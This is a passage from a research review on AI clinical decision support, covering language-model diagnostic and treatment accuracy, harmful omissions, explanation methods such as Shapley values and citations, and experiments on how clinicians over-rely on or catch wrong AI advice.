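AMIE has also interviewed real patients before their clinic appointments. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues report that its list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one for 88 of 98 patients. This figure may be too high, because AMIE could have influenced the diagnoses it was graded against. The clinic's doctors received its list before the appointment, and for 52 patients the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test.

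### Harmful advice and newer models

All the models in these comparisons are out of date. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, and Google has replaced the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models that AMIE used. Newer models have scored higher in tests, but their advice often had gaps.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated 2026) measured harmful advice from language models using 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 (severely harmful to recommend) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). Another language model then matched each system's free-text plan to these actions, and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

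Twenty recent models and four clinical tools that use retrieval made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Recommending nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an important test. Omissions are harder for a doctor to spot than bad recommendations, because a plan can look complete even when something is missing.

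One example shows the more visible kind of error. A woman with advanced skin cancer wanted to continue treatment after a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

The error rates do not predict how many patients would be harmed. The grading was strict, often counting an action as missing if a plan implied it without stating it, and a treating doctor would fill some of the gaps. The cases also came from outpatient care, so they are weak evidence of how the systems would handle a man in septic shock. But the researchers had made the task easier by adding missing details to the cases. When they changed details that should not have affected the advice, every model did worse.

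The four retrieval tools had the lowest rates of severe error and were less affected by irrelevant details. This suggests that the software around a model helps, though Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* that found general-purpose models ahead of specialised clinical tools on other tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Doximity Ask came first in a field that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The head of OpenEvidence, a competitor, objected that the researchers had allowed a re-test. Doximity Ask's first place means little, because Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four tools.

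Fang and colleagues tested 31 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 333 simulated patients. Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases, but it also asked every required question and took every required action in only 29.4% of cases. The figures for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since updated, were 87.4% and 24.3%.

The lower figures look alarming partly because a model fails the whole case if it omits one required action. The typical case has five. A model that completed each one 85% of the time, independently, would complete all five in only 44% of cases, which is also Claude Opus 5's actual rate for completing all required actions. Physicians did not take the test, and they might also fail many cases under this rule. Still, a test that graded only the diagnosis would have missed these omissions.

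Braitsch and colleagues' blood-cancer cases show one way omissions arise. The models had to request information one item at a time, over three rounds. In the first two rounds they obtained about 57% of the available information. In the last round, when they needed genetic results to choose a treatment, they obtained 26%. Models that gathered more information tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). The models rarely invented information, so checking a plan only for false statements would have missed the main problem, which was omissions.

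### Naming a disease and choosing a treatment

A diagnosis usually has one right answer, which a later test may confirm, while a treatment decision may have several reasonable answers. The best treatment depends on the patient's wishes and what the hospital can do. A model can get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient, as Brodeur points out in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*.

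Several studies suggest that models are better at diagnosis than at planning care. In the blood-cancer cases, the models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for weighing alternative diagnoses. In an Oxford study described in The News International's *Is AI reliable for health advice?*, three older models, including GPT-4o, identified the condition in 94.9% of cases but the right course of action in 56.3%. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most of its models, also older ones, matched clinicians' accuracy on ordinary cases but recommended unnecessary care more often. In the clinic study, physicians rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinic doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

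Comparisons with physicians, however, often show a clearer benefit from AI in management than in diagnosis. In the AMIE cardiology trial, the specialists preferred the AI-assisted management plans but found no clear difference in diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 did not measurably improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning (76% with it, 74% without). Their later trial found a benefit for management. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports initial treatment scores of 61.2 out of 100 for physicians, 86.6 for Claude's Opus model, 73.2 for GPT and 62.9 for Gemini.

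The median scores that Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues collected from the cases in Goh's two trials help to reconcile these results:

| Who answered | Six diagnosis cases | Five management cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual references | 74% | 34% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

Every group, including the physicians, scored lower on management than on diagnosis, so a model can be worse at management than at diagnosis and still outscore a physician on both. The columns are not strictly comparable because the two sets of cases had different scoring rules.

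The jump from 42% to 89% on management is striking, but it is based on five cases, and the physicians who graded o1-preview's answers were not those who had graded the earlier ones. A model can also score well by listing many reasonable options without choosing between them. For the man with pneumonia, a panel might give points both for a small dose of fluid and for more norepinephrine. A plan that listed both could get full marks without telling his doctor which to try first.

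## Do explanations help clinicians judge a recommendation?

If an AI system recommends another 500 ml of fluid for the man with pneumonia, his doctor will probably want to know why. Many systems now display an explanation, which is information meant to show why they made a recommendation. A useful explanation would make her more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice, while a merely persuasive one would make her more likely to follow both.

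### Secrecy, training and complexity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) described three reasons why people cannot follow an algorithm's reasoning: its owner may keep it secret, the user may lack the technical training to understand it, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* applies these reasons to medicine and argues that regulation can reduce secrecy and education can make up for missing training, but that complexity is inherent in machine learning.

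A system can be hard to understand for more than one reason. When Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician, they did not yet have its code. With the code, a statistician could look up the value of each of the 25 doses in any of the 750 patient states, but most doctors would not know how. The language model inside HADRec, the medicine recommender, is harder to understand. It has about 7 billion internal numbers, and even if they were all published, reading them would not show why it chose warfarin.

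*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) distinguishes two problems that complexity causes. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's internal numbers, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why a particular input leads to a particular output. Explanations at the bedside mostly address inference opacity. The man's doctor could therefore see a clear explanation of the advice to give him 500 ml and still not know that few patients in the training data resembled him.

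### What clinicians want

Clinicians generally want explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at one American health system, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI system's output increases their trust in it. Seven of the 11 clinicians they interviewed preferred a recommendation with a link to its evidence. But 79% of those surveyed also thought that relying too much on AI could harm patients. While 75% would trust it for a stable patient, only 44% would trust it for a critically ill one.

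In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff compared three kinds of explanation for a heart failure warning. They liked scores for each measurement best and wanted to see them first, but found no single kind sufficient. They also wanted access to short rules that are enough to produce the warning and descriptions of what would have to change for the warning to go away. The researchers caution against treating these descriptions as treatment plans. For example, even if a warning would disappear at a lower heart rate, slowing the patient's heart might not help.

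These studies measured what clinicians like and trust. An explanation could score well on both without helping anyone catch a mistake.

### What each kind of explanation shows

**Feature importance scores** rank a patient's measurements by how much each one affected the system's output. The most common method uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players that comes from game theory. The method divides the difference between the output for this patient and the average output among the patient's measurements.

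Suppose a toy recommender uses only blood pressure and lactate. It recommends 200 ml of fluid for the average patient, an average of 300 ml for patients with this man's blood pressure, and an average of 260 ml for those with his lactate. For a patient with both, it recommends 500 ml. The Shapley value of each measurement is the average of what it adds when the program considers it first and what it adds when the program considers it second:

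blood pressure: ½ (300 − 200) + ½ (500 − 260) = 170 ml

lactate: ½ (260 − 200) + ½ (500 − 300) = 130 ml

The two values add up to 300 ml, the difference between the man's 500 ml and the average 200 ml. Shapley values always add up in this way, as *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) explains. The same paper shows that the values can change with how the data represent a measurement, for instance if a program stores age in bands instead of years.

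The scores can also mislead when they are calculated correctly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which a feature that determines the output gets a score of zero, while irrelevant features get nonzero scores. For a medical example, suppose a system recommends 300 ml for every patient with failing kidneys, whatever their lactate. If the kidneys work, it recommends 400 ml when lactate is high and nothing when lactate is normal. The four combinations of kidney function and lactate level are equally common, so the average recommendation is 250 ml.

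The man has high lactate, but his kidneys are failing, so he gets 300 ml whatever his lactate. If the program adds lactate first, the average rises from 250 to 350 ml, and adding his kidneys lowers it to 300. If it adds his kidneys first, the average rises to 300 and lactate changes nothing. The Shapley value averages the changes from the two orders, which gives ½ (50 − 50) = 0 ml for his kidneys and ½ (100 + 0) = 50 ml for lactate. A doctor who used these scores to check whether the system had allowed for the man's kidneys would wrongly conclude that it had not.

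A reinforcement learning system can show the gap in estimated value between the recommended dose and the alternatives. Suppose it gives 500 ml a value of 62 and 200 ml a value of 60. On the AI Clinician's scale, ignoring discounting, a two-point gap means one extra survivor per 100 patients, so the doctor can see that the choice is close. But the gap comes from the same estimates as the recommendation, so confounding or a few patients who did well by chance can distort both.

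A system can also show the records of similar past patients from its training data that most influenced its advice. A doctor can look for differences between those patients and her own, such as obesity or a different source of infection. But a few records give her little information about the thousands of others the system learned from.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) accept that writing out reasoning steps can make a language model's answer more accurate, but they cite studies in which the steps did not reflect how the model had reached its answer. Users often don't see the full steps. The screen may instead show a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons.

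A doctor can check a claim by reading the guideline the system cites, even if she doesn't know how the model works. But the citation doesn't prove that the model based its answer on the cited passage, and she won't see any sources the system's search missed.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model computed. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a perfectly faithful and complete explanation of an opaque model would be another copy of the model. Any simpler explanation is therefore either unfaithful to some degree or faithful to an unknown degree.

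An explanation can leave a lot out and still be accurate about what it includes, so this argument is weaker than it seems. The value gap, for example, is faithful because it comes directly from the numbers the system uses to choose a dose, though it may still be wrong about the patient.

Doctors can rarely check at the bedside whether an explanation is faithful. They can judge only whether it is plausible, meaning that it fits what they know about medicine. In an experiment by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several intensive care doctors commented that the measurements listed as important to the recommended dose did not seem physiologically plausible. If such a list is faithful, the model may have learned something wrong, or it may have found a pattern doctors don't know about. A language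 model asked to justify the same dose would probably have given more conventional reasons, which would not have alerted the doctors to a possible error.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes the danger that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can lead clinicians to trust the system more than they should. Some researchers call this the white box paradox.

### Doses and eye movements in intensive care

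In a 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues tested feature importance explanations with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor used a computer to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical details. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of important measurements.

The AI's doses changed the doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour without the explanatory list and 85 ml an hour with it. The change in vasopressor prescriptions was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute either way. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. The experiment could not show whether the list improved their judgement, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

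To study where doctors look, the same team then had 19 intensive care physicians wear eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A large screen then showed a recommendation, which the researchers had invented, and the physician could change the prescription. Four of the recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

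Around each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, based on the gap in value
- the predicted change in short-term deaths
- the five most important measurements
- the three most influential training examples.

The physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The extra fixations were mainly on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a clear difference. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), which reports the full experiment with 38 physicians, adds that the physicians did not look back at the patient's chart or monitors significantly more after unsafe advice. Most of them still rejected the unsafe advice,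 so they probably recognised the extreme doses without help from the explanations.

Nagendran and colleagues warn that the study had too few physicians to detect a modest difference in attention to the explanations. The increase from 75 to 94 is about a quarter, which could matter if it is real. The researchers also showed the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe dose for each patient, so a physician who studied them carefully would have found no sign in them that the dose was unsafe. The study is therefore weak evidence against explanations that do change when the advice is bad.

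It is stronger evidence against judging explanations by asking doctors whether they like them. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, and the training examples only 1.4, but their rating of each kind did not correlate with how much they looked at it. How much they looked at an explanation doesn't show whether they understood it, though, and a paragraph of text takes more looks to read than a simple chart.

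### Reasons for right and wrong answers

Researchers can test judgement directly by using medicine questions with a known answer. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 prescribing questions each, with five possible medicines per question. The students divided 100 percentage points among the medicines, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right 73% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned students to see it with or without an explanation.

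Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. One question was about a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right choice and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation correctly listed his test results and made a reasonable case for each drug. It would have read equally well whichever drug was right, so a student could not use the quality of the writing to decide between them.

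Explanations raised accuracy by about 3.3 points on average because the advice was usually right. With effects of this size, they would raise average accuracy for any system that is right more than about 44% of the time. But that average counts all mistakes equally, and a doctor may care more about the cases in which an explanation leads her to abandon the right treatment. Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to able students who were suitably unsure of their answers, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points.

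Showing students the model's probabilities did not protect them when its advice was wrong. In those cases, explanations lowered their performance by 6.6 points if the advice came with probabilities and by 3.1 points if it did not. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanations removed the doubt students should have felt when they saw a probability such as 70%.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a different pattern outside medicine. On visual puzzles, people recovered from the AI's mistakes 37.5% of the time when they saw its probabilities and 16.2% when they saw a language model's explanation. On written reasoning questions, people recovered most often when they saw explanations, probably because readers can check an argument about a text against the text itself, while a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check.

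### Citations and CORA

Citations should be easier to check than reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

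Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To see how the physicians used the advice, the researchers looked at the cases in which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

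When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The cited passage might have been about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settled the question. Physicians kept their right answer in the other 8 cases (34.8%), but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

The experiment also doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more highly. No group saw the answers without citations, and some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

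Still, the physicians' ratings helped predict whether CORA was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. A doctor who checks the sources and finds nothing that supports the advice therefore has good reason to doubt it more. Finding a passage that seems to support the advice is weaker evidence than the physicians took it to be.

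### Reasoning and lists in radiology

The most favourable result for written reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans.

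Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points ahead of those who saw a diagnosis alone and 9.7 points ahead of those who saw a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the model's errors, but their detailed figures support only part of this:

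| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first choice) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also right. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better because they agreed more often with right diagnoses, and because GPT-4 gave more right diagnoses when it wrote out its reasoning.

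Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this second advantage. Reasoning still did better after they adjusted statistically for GPT-4's accuracy. Reasoning no longer had a significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, but this restriction also removed many of the cases in which the format could have mattered.

The list format looks dangerous because radiologists usually agreed with GPT-4's first choice even when it was wrong. A list of five diagnoses may seem complete and discourage doctors from considering others. But the format may not fully explain this agreement, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and radiologists working alone might also have misdiagnosed some of the cases it got wrong in the list.

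### Accuracy on similar past cases

A system can show how often it has been right about similar cases, instead of explaining its advice. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 272 American adults, who guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI helping them was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second, simpler model on the AI's past mistakes to sort cases into groups for which the AI was more or less reliable. One display might read "82.5% accuracy for similar individuals".

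| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. People who saw accuracy on similar cases had about twice the odds of following a correct prediction, compared with people who saw only the prediction. When a prediction was wrong and the displayed accuracy was suitably low, their odds of following it fell by almost half.

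When the figure for similar cases was high but the helper's prediction was wrong, people who saw the figure had nearly twice the odds of following the wrong answer as people who saw no figure. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the helper's wrong predictions came with a high figure. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which applies these results to physicians, describes the figure as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original data do not support that. A misleading confidence score appeared to do more harm than a misleading figure for similar cases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

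The participants in this study were not doctors, and guessing incomes is very different from treating sepsis. The method would transfer most easily to diagnosis, where later tests often show whether a system was right. A hospital cannot count how often a system's past advice on fluid doses was right, because no later test shows whether a dose was the best one. It could show the doctor how many similar patients had received the recommended dose. That would help the doctor spot advice based on very few records, but it would not measure accuracy.

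### Better judgement or more agreement

Accuracy on similar cases and confidence scores have the best evidence for helping people tell good advice from bad, provided the figures are reliable. Citations may help a doctor who is prepared to reject advice when the sources don't support it, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Written reasoning mostly makes people agree with the model more often. This improves average accuracy when the model is usually right, but neither the students nor the radiologists became better at rejecting its mistakes. Feature importance did not increase agreement in intensive care. No experiment described here tested the value gap or similar past patients separately.

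Explanations seem most useful when they give the doctor something to check against a source other than the model. If the screen shows that the system based its advice on a norepinephrine dose of 0.05, the man's doctor can look at the pump, see 0.35 and discard the advice. If the only explanation is that more fluid will improve his circulation, she has nothing new to check, so she may have to recognise a bad dose from her own knowledge of the patient. Whether she is entitled to follow unexplained advice is a separate, ethical question.

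## Do clinicians notice when a recommendation is wrong?

Explanations rarely help doctors catch a system's mistakes, so doctors must rely mostly on their own knowledge of medicine and of the patient. Experiments on how well they do this have had very different results. In a simulated intensive care unit, physicians stopped most of the dangerous doses. In another experiment, radiologists misjudged most of the mammograms for which a computer gave a wrong suggestion.

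### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

A study has to measure both how often doctors accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. If it measured only one, a doctor who accepted or rejected every recommendation could get a perfect score without using any judgement.

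*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a single score can mislead. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the right advice, so they responded appropriately in only 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted everything. More detailed advice with explanations raised the score from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because participants accepted more of both right and wrong advice. They became no better at telling the two apart.

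Chanda and colleagues tested the citation system CORA with dermatology physicians and used a stricter measure, counting only the decisions in which following or rejecting the advice would change the result. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Physicians did distinguish right advice from wrong, switching nearly twice as often when it would help as when it would hurt, but they still gave up a right answer about a third of the time when CORA disagreed with it.

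### Extreme doses on a simulated ward

The eye-tracking study from the last section was part of a larger experiment with 38 intensive care physicians, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The AI's advice was unsafe in 76 of the 228 trials, and the physicians chose their own doses before they saw the AI's. The researchers had told them that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it on current patients.

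After seeing each recommendation, the physicians said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, stating that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice and 29% rejected safe advice. But the 92% includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the dose, and the 29% does not. After seeing safe advice, 36% of physicians asked for a senior opinion. Counted the same way as the 92%, the figure for safe advice would be between 36% and 65%.

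Calling a senior colleague is a sensible response to a worrying dose, and unsafe advice led physicians to do it more often. Requests for senior help rose from 40% before the physicians saw any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70% and 28%). This safeguard works only if someone senior is available, which is less likely at night.

The 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped would matter more in practice, because a real system would presumably give unsafe advice much less often than one time in three. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians would stop about 8 of those 10 at the rates in this experiment, along with 287 of the 990 safe ones. Stopping some of those 287 would do no harm, since a physician can reasonably prefer a different safe dose. But a hospital that bought the system for its better doses would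 lose much of the benefit, and staff might start to treat stopping it as routine.

The unsafe doses were also extreme. In one case the system recommended a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking. The researchers acknowledge that such obvious errors may have made physicians seem better at stopping unsafe advice than they would be in practice. Even so, physicians let about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses through, and in about 6 of those cases they did not ask for help.

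Stopping a dose is not the only response that matters, because advice can also change what the doctor prescribes. The researchers measured this as:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

The influence score measures how far a physician moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, where 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely. A physician who first chose 0.20 micrograms of norepinephrine, saw a recommendation of 0.60 and settled on 0.24 would score 0.04/0.40, or 0.1. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Physicians changed vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, mainly because the unsafe doses were further from what they had first chosen. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask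 for a second opinion, which would have given a colleague a chance to correct the dose.

In half of the unsafe trials, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried up to three times to change the physician's decision. This rarely worked, but two junior physicians who had decided to stop an unsafe dose changed their minds and allowed it.

### Plausible errors in diagnosis

Other experiments used errors that were harder to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but they still rated only 45.5% correctly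 when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians trained to use AI would still be misled by its errors. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult a ready-made recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations, which they intended to be subtle but clinically significant.

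| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the whole loss in reasoning score came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 28 points in each of those. The physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss may therefore have been greater among those who read the faulty advice.

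The researchers conclude that the errors induced automation bias, but the trial can't fully support this because no group worked without ChatGPT. The difference between the groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 73%, for example, then good advice raised the first group to 85%, and the faulty advice did the second group no harm on average.

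Other studies show more directly that wrong advice can do damage. In the CORA experiment, physicians gave up correct answers they had already written down. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians marked-up images as explanations did not significantly reduce the loss.

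Clinicians may follow advice even when they doubt it, so asking them only how much they trust it may not show whether they will follow it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

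### A warning and a traffic light

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a way to make physicians more careful. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone received faulty advice in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw a warning with ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a coloured light with a score for each recommendation.

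According to the register entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the researchers planned to set the light's colour by asking three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, to rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

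Physicians who saw the warning and the coloured light scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could be anywhere from slight to large, but the light is easy to add. This is one of the few randomised results in which an addition to the screen helped physicians who were receiving wrong advice.

The test probably overstated how well the signal works, because the researchers had inserted the errors into otherwise competent text, where another language model may easily detect them. Models trained on similar data are more likely to share the mistakes they make naturally, and in those cases all three might approve the wrong answer and turn the light green. The reported score combines all six cases, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from accepting right advice with more confidence. The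 trial also cannot separate the effect of the general warning from that of the light.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from experience that a system is unreliable, with 223 physicians in two experiments. They invented a disease, Lyndsay syndrome, and an experimental drug for it. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to the drug and 30 less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug and found out immediately whether the patient had recovered.

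The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
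|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug (105 physicians)** | | |
| Share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Rated effectiveness (right answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Useless drug (118 physicians)** | | |
| Share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness (right answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The false labels would have harmed patients in the first experiment. Physicians gave the drug to about 10 fewer of the 30 patients labeled "less sensitive", and at these recovery rates about 5 of those 10 would have failed to recover because they didn't get it. In the second experiment, physicians believed the labels and also thought that a useless drug worked.

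The physicians' own choices may have made it harder for them to see that the drug did nothing. In the second experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to 23 or 24 of the "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover, which made the drug look effective. To discover otherwise, the physician had to notice that untreated patients recovered at about the same rate (four or five out of six or seven). A program that learns from hospital records has the same problem when there is little overlap between the kinds of patients who were treated and those who were not.

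In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI more reliable, or thought better of AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more than the others. Vinas and colleagues conclude that most physicians failed to use the evidence in front of them, although the averages do not show how many individuals did.

The task was very unlike medical practice. The physicians, recruited online, knew nothing about each patient except the label, so they had no symptoms or test results to check it against. But they had some advantages over a doctor on a ward. They saw 60 patients with the same disease in one session, and each outcome was immediate and unambiguous. If the man with pneumonia gets 500 ml of fluid and dies nine days later, his doctor will not know whether the fluid contributed.

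### A sepsis model in complex cases

Most of these experiments used advice that was either clearly right or clearly wrong. Doctors treating sepsis more often get advice that is partly right, about patients for whom experts disagree on the best treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied such advice in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first on past records and then with physicians.

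Their system was trained on 21,065 patients from MIMIC-IV. For a new patient, it finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' stays and groups them by the treatment that doctors gave next. The 12 possible treatments combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove fluid) with three about vasopressors (none, one or several). The system recommends the treatment that was followed by the lowest rate of death in hospital.

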